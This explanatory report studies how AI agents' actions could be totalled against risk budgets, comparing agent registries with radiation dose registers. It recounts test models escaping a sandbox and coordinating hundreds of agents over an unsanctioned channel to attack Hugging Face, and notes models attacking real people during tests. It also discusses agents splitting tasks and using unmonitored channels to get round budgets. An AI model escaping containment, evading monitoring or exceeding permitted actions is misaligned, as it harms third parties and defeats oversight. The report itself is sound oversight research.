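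Some harms also take several steps, and the actions leading to them aren't independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines tests in which a developer divides a dangerous task into milestones and gives the agent a few attempts at each one. These tests provide evidence about single attempts, but an agent in use may make a long series of them. Suppose a task has five milestones, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of passing each. The chance of passing all five in one run is 1 in 100,000, so if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it will need about 100,000 runs on average. If it keeps its progress, it will need only about 50 attempts at individual milestones.

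Those 50 attempts could come from 50 different instances, if each one passes its progress to the next. Instances have already cooperated on a large scale. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. Keeping a separate total for each agent would have divided this one attack among about 700 records.

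### Keeping a running total

An action budget is a cap on the total risk or number of actions that an AI system may accumulate in a period. Several papers from 2026 combine such a budget with a gatekeeper. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) borrows from insurance by having the gatekeeper put a price on each action's risk. The gatekeeper allows the action only if the price fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise, it may substitute a safer action or pass the decision to someone else.

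*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes keeping a similar total over the steps of a task. If the next step would exceed the remaining budget, the agent has to propose another, which goes through the same check. If a step would use up the budget exactly, the agent may take it but must then stop.

Both methods would help with one agent working through one task. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a firm with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate, and the firm was willing to risk $250,000 per trading day. An alert about rising prices gave all the agents a reason to buy at the same time. Every order stayed within the agent's own cap, but the firm exceeded its limit in all 300 runs.

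| Agents | Amount at risk with individual caps only |
|---|---|
| 10 | within the firm's limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit |

With one shared budget, the amount at risk stayed near half the limit regardless of the number of agents. The system reserved part of the budget before each order went out and refused any order that didn't fit. Mohammadi also tried halting the agents once losses reached the limit. The firm still ended at 1.03 times its limit when it learned of losses instantly, and at 2.2 times when it learned of them 50 time steps late. A dose register that receives readings after the exposure has the same weakness.

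A shared budget may block some good orders. When the budget equalled the firm's limit, all the routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14 per cent of those in the later rush did. The budget also works only if the system prices each action correctly. If someone labels a non-refundable payment as refundable, or many losses have a common cause that the prices don't reflect, the real loss can still exceed the limit. The figure of 48 shows what can happen when an alert reaches every agent at once, but not how often real agents would behave this way.

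All the agents in the simulation belonged to one firm, so it was clear whose total to keep. If they had belonged to 50 firms, each with the same $250,000 limit, a single order of up to $50,000 would have been well within any firm's limit. The combined rush to buy would have been just as large, but each firm's total would have included only its own order.

### One system acting through many accounts

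Consumer agents similarly spread their actions across companies. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working when the user closes the app. With permission, it can use the user's saved passwords to sign in to websites. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that Dots run on the GPT-6 Astra model and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

Suppose a Dot notices that its user's internet bill has gone up, finds a cheaper offer and switches the user to it once they agree. OpenAI records this under the user's ChatGPT account. The old and new internet companies each have a customer account, the email provider has the messages, and the bank has the payment. All five records are in the user's name, and the four outside companies may not be able to tell that an agent did the work. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which would make at least their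 messages easier to recognise.

Muse similarly runs each user's agent on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). Meta arranged for Muse to pay through Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe could therefore add up the purchases it handles, but not the emails Muse sends or the appointments it books. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon denied Muse access and told users that "unauthorized AI" breaks its conditions of use. Amazon must therefore be able to recognise Muse at least some of the time.

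Someone who uses both OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse could connect them to the same inbox and bank account. OpenAI could count the Dot's actions and Meta could count Muse's, but neither company would have the total for that person.

### Five possible holders of the record

A registry could record an AI system's actions under the model's weights, a model version, an instance, an operator's account, or the person or firm the system acts for. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. A version is a named release, such as GPT-6 Astra.

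| Holder of the record | What the total would capture | What it would miss | How someone could reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every exact copy, whoever runs it | Copies that someone has trained further | Change the weights slightly |
| Model version | All use of one release, by every operator | Earlier and later releases with the same flaw | Release a new version |
| Instance | One conversation or task | Other copies working on the same thing | Start a new instance |
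| Operator's account | Everything done through one account with one provider | The operator's accounts with other providers | Open a new account |
| Person or firm | All the agents that act for them, from any developer | A flaw shared by many people's agents | Set up another company or use someone else's identity |

A model's weights are easy to identify. A standard calculation turns them into a short fingerprint, and two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical. But fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further, changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. A registry that identified systems by fingerprint would start an empty record for the fine-tuned model, even though the model may still have nearly all the flaws of the original.

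A cap on a model's total would also penalise a model for having many users. If the agents of a quarter of Muse's 10 million users, or 2.5 million people, each took one action a day with a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, there would be about 25 serious harms a day. Each user's risk would be only about 0.4 per cent over a year. A fixed cap on the model would cut off millions of people who had each taken very little risk, so the developer would be under pressure to raise it. Meta faced a similar problem in Muse's first week, when it had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected.

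It is hard to decide whether a new version of an AI system should inherit the previous version's record. The old record makes the new version look too dangerous if the update removed the flaw that caused past harms, but an empty record makes it look too safe if the flaw remains. Radiation protection doesn't have this problem because a worker keeps the same body throughout their career. A cautious rule would carry the record over unless the developer can show that the flaw is gone.

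An instance is the smallest of the five units. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define it roughly as one chat session, with one initial user and one history of interaction. Asking a chatbot to write its answer again creates a new instance. A record this detailed would help investigate a complaint about a particular conversation. It would be of little use for a running total, because the user could reset the total with one click.

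Accounts last longer than instances, and platforms already have them. But Chan and colleagues point out that an account only separates one user's AI activity from another's, and doesn't show which AI system took an action. The access tokens that let software use a service usually don't identify the same user or system on a different service. An operator's account may also combine the actions of thousands of customers.

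The person or firm is the nearest equivalent to a worker, because governments already have ways of identifying people and companies. This record is also the hardest for an individual to reset, though a firm could do so more easily by dividing its agents among subsidiaries. If someone uses the same Dot for household errands and office work, it isn't obvious whether an action belongs to the user's total or the employer's. If the 20 operators in the earlier example were independent firms acting for themselves, this method would give 20 totals of 0.5 per cent each, and nobody would have the 9.5 per cent.

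Radiation registries could avoid these choices because a dose harms the person who receives it, so it is natural to keep the count by person. Any harm from an AI agent's actions falls mostly on its user or other people, and none falls on the system itself, so the best unit depends on the purpose of the total. A total used to cap someone's spending should follow the person who pays. If the purpose is to find a flaw that affects everybody's agents, the total should follow the version, including its fine-tuned copies as far as they can be traced.

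A registry could use more than one definition of an AI system. If each log entry included the fingerprint, version, instance, account and person, the same entries could be totaled by any of the five. The NRC similarly counts the same dose reports first by licensee and then by worker. Chan and colleagues also suggest that an AI system's ID could link to past incidents at several levels, such as those involving one instance, one user, one version or all versions.

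### How copies multiply a budget

If each of k instances has its own budget of L, the total they may use is:

$$k \times L$$

If the operator can also restart each instance r times with a fresh budget, the total rises to:

$$k \times (1 + r) \times L$$

Suppose each instance may take 100 actions, each with the usual 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm. The risk from one instance is about 0.1 per cent, and the risk from 20 instances is about 2 per cent. If the operator restarts each of the 20 four times, they can take 10,000 actions in total, and the risk is again 9.5 per cent, although no instance has exceeded its budget.

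The worker who received 18 mSv at each of three jobs exceeded the limit in the same way. But that worker could be in only one place at a time, and each job took months, so there were few separate totals. A program can start 1,000 instances in seconds, so an AI system could have far more.

One solution is to divide the limit L equally among the k instances, as the NRC suggested for workers with two employers. This works if k is fixed in advance, but an instance that needs little can't transfer its unused share to one that needs more, and a new instance would have no share.

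When agents can start other agents, a better rule is that each new instance must take its budget from the one that created it. If an instance with 60 actions left starts two others and gives each of them 20, it keeps 20, and the total is still 60. Enforcing this would require a record of which instance created which. Chan and colleagues propose recording these links in the ID, mainly so that investigators can trace a harmful campaign back to its source. A user could still get round the rule by starting each instance separately, unless there was also a cap on the user.

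What counts as one AI system is already a practical question for Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a member of a company's ChatGPT workspace can create one personal Dot there. Someone who also pays for a private subscription could have one Dot at work and another at home. According to the headline of *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026), users will soon be able to control several. If each Dot had a monthly cap of $500, a person with four could spend $2,000 a month. Applying the cap to the person's payment account instead would limit the total to $500.

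### Proposals for identifying agents

An ID has to be hard to fake before anyone can rely on the total attached to it. Chan and colleagues propose an ID that combines an identifier for the instance with information about it, such as the name of the company that runs it. They note that someone could cheat by altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in another company's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two. The third is like putting one worker's badge on another, and preventing it requires a secure link between the ID and what the instance sends.

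"IDs for AI Systems" recommends limited trials of IDs, mainly where an AI system can have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people. A payment service might process requests without an ID more slowly, but the paper suggests that services should still admit AI instances that lack one. A total based on these IDs would have the same weakness as Australia's voluntary dose register, because a missing entry could mean either that nothing happened or that the instance had no ID.

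Other work describes products or the people behind them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the capabilities and safety features of 30 widely used agents. Its entries can help a buyer or regulator compare products, but each entry covers every copy of a product, so it can't show which copy took a particular action.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to look at how agents should prove who they are. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk given that November. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity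 and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the subject as agents with access to a company's systems. Applying identity standards to these agents would help a company control the ones on its own network, but it wouldn't link them to copies of the same model at another company unless both companies used a common identifier.

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would make some registration compulsory. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026. It would require large platforms to admit users' agents on the same terms as users. The companies that provide the agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and the agents would have to keep auditable records in real time. NIST would find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions. As Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, the register would list providers, so all of one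 company's agents would share one entry. The bill was before a Senate committee in July, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

Estonia has proposed to register agents by the person they act for. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for what he called an AI personal identification code. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), such a code should make it possible to restrict an agent, for example by letting it only view data or act only within a set financial limit.

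The first version of the draft law would have let companies register agents and let each person register several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government then narrowed it to one agent per individual. This happens to remove the multiplication problem, since k is 1 and a financial limit of L stays at L, provided that people don't also use unregistered agents. But the register is meant to show on whose behalf an agent acts, so someone would still have to add up the actions.

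The State Chancellery had approved the draft by the October deadline, but no ministry had. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called it incomplete and contradictory. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told the broadcaster ERR that a registered code doesn't make an agent secure unless the agent can also prove its identity and sign documents as reliably as a person with an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, anyone who copied the code might be able to act as that agent, and their actions would go into the wrong person's record.

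### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own or rented computers without an account with the developer. The developer can't count, update or shut down these instances, or recall copies that people have already saved.

| Holder of the record | What happens when people run their own copies |
|---|---|
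| Model weights | The fingerprint still works for exact copies, but only if the user reports it; a small change produces a new one |
| Model version | Users can rename or alter the model, and the developer doesn't know how much they use it |
| Instance | Nobody outside the user's computer knows how many there are, so k is unknown |
| Operator's account | There may be no account with an AI provider, though there may be one with a cloud company |
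| Person or firm | The total can still include actions on platforms that check identity, such as banks |

The first three records then depend almost entirely on the user's honesty. A user wanting to avoid a cap could delete the identifier from the software, or run a second copy and report only the first. Honest users' records would also have gaps, since many would never think to report.

Records tied to a person or firm are the most reliable. To buy something, for example, an agent needs a payment account, and banks have to identify their customers whether a person or a program gives the instructions. The bank could add up the payments without knowing which model made them. A regulator could therefore cap what one person's agents spend through a bank, even if the agents run on downloaded models. It would be much harder to discover that 1,000 customers' losses came from copies of the same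 faulty model.

Compulsory registration would also be easier to avoid. The American bill would have agents enter platforms through a separate interface, where the platform can check their registration. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Someone could run a downloaded model this way, and the platform would record only a visit from an existing customer. If the agent is doing work that needs no account, such as searching the internet for computers with weak security, there may be no named record to add up.

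## Who would record an AI system's actions and add them up

When a Dot finds its user a cheaper internet contract, OpenAI, two internet companies, an email provider and a bank each hold part of the record. No common register collects these parts. Each company keeps its log for its own purposes, such as sending bills, tracing faults or catching fraud, so the contents differ.

| Who keeps the log | What it usually contains | What it leaves out |
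|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to its model and the model's responses, by account | What the same person's other agents did |
| Operator | What its own agents did on its own systems | What other operators did with the same model |
| Platform, such as a shop or bank | Orders or payments, by customer | Often, whether an agent placed the order and which model it ran on |
| Cloud provider | Chips rented and hours used, by customer | What the customer's software did |

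Adding these logs together would count some actions more than once. One purchase can appear in the developer's log, the shop's and the bank's, so a register that added all three would show three purchases. European sites run the same risk when a passbook contains both an electronic reading and a laboratory result for one exposure. For AI agents, someone would have to decide whose entry to count for each kind of action.

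### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general law on AI logs. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and some that serve as safety components in products. The provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, the Act's term for an operator, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can ask for the logs but don't receive them routinely.

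Six months would be enough for a monthly total of purchases but too short for the longer total that software changes need.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's starting dates, moves the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

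The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the 2024 text, the provider of a high-risk system normally has up to 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 days after a death and 2 after such a disruption. This duty formally began in August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

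Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

Even the full set of rules would not produce a running total. A shopping agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the rules would not require its operator to log its purchases. Incident reports cover only harm that has already happened, so the 20 operators in the earlier example, with a risk of 0.5 per cent each, would have nothing to report until one of them caused serious harm. American overexposure reports have the same limitation.

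### What companies already share

Developers exchange some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the industry body's members signed in March 2025. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and they may use what they receive only for safety and security.

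The Frontier Model Forum's update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), but doesn't give numbers. This is like nuclear plants warning one another about a faulty valve, which may prevent harm at other sites but doesn't show how large a dose a particular worker has received.

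The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. That is a good reason to keep a compulsory register of actions separate from the Forum, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny of its totals might otherwise stop sharing information about jailbreaks too.

Some information is public. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven reports on misuse that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, including some on covert influence operations. These reports mainly cover activity on OpenAI's own services, so if a group also used a rival's model, OpenAI might see only part of the group's activity.

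In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). This could help them recognise the same group on several services. But the arrangement covers only people suspected of theft. A register has to include everyone, because nobody knows in advance whose total will be high.

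Competition law may discourage wider sharing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees no need for an exemption to work with its rivals on safety. Two US senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for information on loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. Routine counts of customers' purchases don't obviously fit any of these categories.

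Two newer bodies are still being planned. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), wants to set up one of them, a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The exchange would cover threats involving agents, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

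Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's Chinese account of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the authority would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Meta is not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so that round would not cover its Muse agent.

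### Adding up computing across cloud providers

The closest precedent for adding up a total across companies concerns computing power. Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, and many developers rent them from cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require these providers to identify customers renting chips on this scale, much as banks must identify theirs.

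Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe how cloud providers could record how much computing each large customer used, compare it with what the customer told the government, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Providers already have most of the data they would need, because they charge by the chip and the hour. Even a customer who gives a false name can hardly alter the number of chips on the bill.

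A simple estimate of the computing a customer has used is:

$$C = n \times s \times t \times u$$

where n is the number of chips, s is the most operations each can do per second, t is the time in seconds, and u is the share of that maximum the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of the maximum. The total is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, so this run would have been below the threshold. If the developer trained the same model on as many chips at a second provider, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁶. The run would then be reportable, but neither provider's records would show it.

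Heim and colleagues suggest several ways to catch a split run, including having providers exchange information while protecting customers' secrets, and measuring how fast a customer uses computing as well as the total. Suppose a developer trains a model for 25 days at each of four providers in turn, using 10²⁴ operations a day. Each provider's total is a quarter of the threshold, but the daily rate is the same as for an unsplit run, so a provider that checked the rate could notice the run.

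The third defence is the small number of providers. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models use, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share of a next-generation run below it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that fewer than ten providers can handle such work, so at least one would see a total above the threshold. The argument is weaker for smaller runs, since a run that needs twice the threshold could be split among three providers with each share below it.

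Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which would link jobs from the same customer. The reports could use a customer number instead of a name. They aim to slow evasion so much that a run of about 100 days would take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They don't expect to make evasion impossible.

They conclude that detection is probably feasible, based on working through possible scenarios under five assumptions. One of these, that providers report large jobs, is so far only partly true. The US Department of Commerce proposed customer checks for foreign users of American cloud services in January 2024, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted. President Trump revoked the executive order with the 10²⁶ threshold in January 2025.

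An agent's actions would be much harder to total than training runs. Fewer than ten companies can supply the computing for a large run, but agents can act on thousands of websites, and a single action, such as a purchase, uses very little computing. Each website might record only a small share of what an agent does. Cloud records could still provide an upper limit on the number of copies running, because each copy needs some computing. That would help when an operator rents chips and under-reports how many copies it runs.

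### What the parts of a dose registry would become

The table lists AI equivalents for six features of radiation registries and rules. Each equivalent marked as an inference extends a radiation rule to AI agents.

| Radiation rule | Equivalent for AI agents | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory coverage | All large developers and platforms report agents' actions | Heim and colleagues propose it for computing; an inference for actions |
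| Someone other than the employer reads the dosimeter | A bank, platform or cloud provider does the counting | Heim and colleagues propose it for computing; an inference for actions |
| Deduction for missing records | A smaller budget for each period without a log | Inference |
| No extra allowance without a complete history | Unused budget carries over only if the logs are complete | Inference |
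| Low recording threshold | The register counts small actions too | Heim and colleagues suggest it for computing; an inference for actions |
| Badge checked against electronic dosimeter | The developer's log checked against the platform's | Heim and colleagues propose it for computing; an inference for actions |

Coverage would need to be compulsory. A register that covered only the largest AI developers would miss an operator that spread its work over several small ones, as the American dose register misses modest doses at unlisted workplaces. Differences between countries' rules could leave another gap. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could drive developers and cloud providers to countries with weaker ones, and recommend international standards.

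A developer that counts its own agents' actions stands to gain from a low count, as does a contractor that reads its own workers' radiation badges. Banks and cloud providers are better placed to keep the count because they have less to gain. But some developers run their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues say that both sides then have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection, and suggest that regulators might inspect data centres directly.

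An independent recorder can still miss part of the total, as happened at Fukushima when dosimeters were covered with lead. Similarly, a bank can accurately count every payment that goes through it but miss a purchase that an AI agent makes by another route.

Suppose an operator has a budget of 100 units of risk for four weeks. It has used a total of 10 units in two documented weeks, and the log for the third week is missing. If the register deducts a quarter of the budget for the missing week, the operator has 100 − 10 − 25 = 65 units left, which gives it a reason to find the log.

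This deduction is less reliable for software than for workers, because an agent could have used all 100 units in a few minutes of the missing week. A deduction of 25 would be safe only if the platform had enforced a cap of 25 units a week. Without such a cap, the cautious choice is to deduct the whole budget. The platform would also need to be required to supply its log. Otherwise, an operator could lose its allowance because another company didn't respond.

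An AI register could follow the NRC's 2026 proposal for workers and let operators carry over unused budget only if they had every log. Heim and colleagues make the related suggestion that developers with a pattern of risky behaviour might face stricter oversight before they could buy computing power.

There is a good argument against any carry-over. If an operator saved 100 units a month for a year, its agents could use 1,200 at once, and copies of one model may all fail together. The model may also have changed while the operator was saving, so its good record may no longer apply.

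If a register ignores any action that scores less than 1 unit, an operator could take 300 actions of 0.5 units each, for a total of 150, and the register would show zero. Recording every detail of millions of small actions would be expensive and intrusive, but a platform could instead report how many there were. A count of 300 actions below 1 unit would show that they add up to less than 300 units, much as a note that a radiation dose was too small to record still sets an upper limit on that dose.

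The Frontier Model Forum argues that an overly broad definition of an incident produces so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. This is a fair objection when people have to read each report, but it matters much less for a running total, because a computer can easily add up a million small entries.

If an agent's own log shows 380 payments and the bank's shows 400, someone can look for the 20 that are missing. This check should work better than comparing dosimeter readings, because payments can be matched one by one. Two genuine radiation readings often differ by several per cent, which can hide a false one.

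Recording works less well if someone has to infer what happened. In laboratory tests, software that classified computing jobs from technical data was right about 95 per cent of the time. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator, since it could mean about 50 false alarms among 1,000 honest jobs. Two logs also need separate sources, because if the shop copies its figures from the agent's developer, agreement between the logs doesn't show that the figures are accurate.

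### Three operators and one budget

A register can have perfect records and still fail to enforce a limit. Suppose three operators share a budget of 100 units, and 60 have been used. All three check the register at the same moment, and each sees 40 units left. If each then uses 40, the total is:

$$60 + 3 \times 40 = 180$$

Every operator has obeyed the figure it saw. In general, if k operators check at the same time, a budget of B with U already used can reach:

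$$U + k\,(B - U)$$

With 20 operators instead of three, the total could reach 860. Faster reporting would make this less common but couldn't rule it out, because all the operators may check before any of them acts.

Dose registers rarely have this problem, because a worker can be at only one site at a time.

The remedy is for each operator to reserve a share before acting. The register handles requests one at a time and subtracts each reservation immediately, so the next operator sees only what is left. When an operator finishes, it returns whatever it didn't use.

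| What happens | Used | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Operator A reserves 25 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Operator B asks for 25 and accepts 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Operator C asks for 10 and has to wait | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A finishes, having used 18 | 78 | 15 | 7 |
| C reserves the remaining 7 | 78 | 22 | 0 |

The three columns always add up to 100, so the operators together can't exceed the budget as long as each stays within its reservation. Mohammadi's simulated firm used the same method for its purchasing agents. Extending the method to unrelated operators is an inference, and doing so would be harder because they would all have to trust one register.

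If each reservation request takes a tenth of a second, an agent that makes 10,000 of them one after another waits nearly 17 minutes. Reserving enough for 50 actions at a time would cut the wait to 20 seconds, but large reservations hold budget that others could use. In the example, eight operators that each reserved 5 units would take all 40, and a ninth would have to wait even if none of the eight had acted yet.

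The register also needs a rule for reservations that nobody returns. If an operator's system crashes while it holds 15 units, those units stay blocked. The register could release them after an hour, but if the system restarts and then completes the action, the total may go over 100. To prevent this, the platform would have to check that the reservation is still valid before accepting the action.

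The larger drawback is central control. If the register stops working, either all the agents stop or they act without a limit. Whoever runs it can also shut out an operator by refusing its requests, and an attacker could stop thousands of businesses by disabling one system. Dose registers avoid most of these dangers because they don't approve jobs in advance, so a worker can carry on for a day if the register is offline.

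One compromise would be to require reservations only for actions that could cause serious harm and total the rest afterwards. Another is to split the remaining budget in advance, as the NRC suggested for two employers. Splitting it requires no communication while the agents are working, but in the example an operator that needed 25 units would have to stop at its share of 13.

### Adding up figures without revealing them

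A log of an agent's actions can contain someone's purchases, messages and medical appointments, which reveal far more about them than a radiation dose does. It can also give competitors information about a company's customers and sales. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could protect privacy by reporting to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would work for a breach that one provider can see, but not for a total across providers, because when a customer splits an activity between them, each one may have no grounds for suspicion.

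A cryptographic method called secure aggregation lets a register learn a total without learning the figures behind it. Suppose operators A, B and C have used 12, 30 and 18 units. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

- A and B choose 41, so A adds 41 and B subtracts it.
- A and C choose 88, so A adds 88 and C subtracts it.
- B and C choose 17, so B adds 17 and C subtracts it.

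A then reports 12 + 41 + 88 = 141, B reports 30 − 41 + 17 = 6, and C reports 18 − 88 − 17 = −87. The three reports add up to 60, the true total, because the random numbers cancel out. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that a single report reveals nothing useful about the operator's figure.

The method keeps each company's figure private, so it can't detect a false one. If B enters 3 instead of 30, the total will be 33 and nothing will look wrong. If a developer and a bank both include the same payment, the register can't remove the duplicate because it has no individual entries to compare. Companies would need to agree beforehand on who counts what, and an auditor would need to inspect some of the original logs.

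An investigator also can't tell from a total which operator was responsible for exceeding the budget, so lawmakers would have to specify when companies must reveal their entries. Small groups offer little privacy, because if only two operators take part, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from a published total.

Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. Companies could send it encrypted logs, and it could match entries, remove duplicates and release only the total. Heim and colleagues describe similar techniques for letting a developer prove facts about a training run without showing its code or data. In 2024 these techniques still needed testing in normal commercial use. Everyone would also have to trust the chip's maker.

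Both methods still need a common identifier. Adding up the actions of one person's agents across a bank, a shop and two developers requires all four to know that their entries concern the same person. A number could replace the person's name, but someone would still have to issue it and check who receives it.

### Where the comparison with radiation fails

A worker might take three months to receive 18 mSv, but an agent that takes one action a second would use up a budget of 100 actions in less than two minutes. A dose register can therefore be useful even when its figures are weeks old, while an AI register with a delay of a day could only record that the budget had been used up. To enforce a limit on agents, a register has to be part of the gatekeeper, which would make it both powerful and fragile.

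Radiation workers may hide a dose to keep their jobs, but they have some reason to want the total to be right because their own health is at risk. An AI operator has no such reason if its agents harm strangers. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Those people had no part in the tests and no log to check. Operators would probably need to face fines or liability for damage before they cared as much as radiation workers do about a missing record.

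AI actions have no agreed unit of risk. The sievert depends on weighting factors that specialists worked out from decades of evidence, and countries use much the same factors. Nobody has comparable factors for an email, a payment and a software change. If one operator scores a software change as 1 unit and another scores the same change as 20, adding their totals is meaningless.

A register could total dollars spent or computing used, since the units are much the same everywhere, but neither is a good measure of harm. An agent could do more damage by deleting a hospital's records, which costs nothing, than by buying a $2,000 sofa. Separate budgets for money, messages and software changes would avoid the false precision of a single combined score, but there would be no way to tell whether an operator with high totals in two of them was riskier than one with a very high total in the third.

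Finally, an AI system may act strategically. Radiation doesn't respond to the dosimeter, so a reading is false only if someone falsifies it or makes a mistake in wearing or reading the badge. An AI system trying to finish a task may treat a budget as an obstacle, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. A task can also be divided among systems so that no single log shows all of it. A system's own log is therefore the least reliable source for its total, and the count should be kept somewhere the system can't alter it, such as at the bank that makes the payment.
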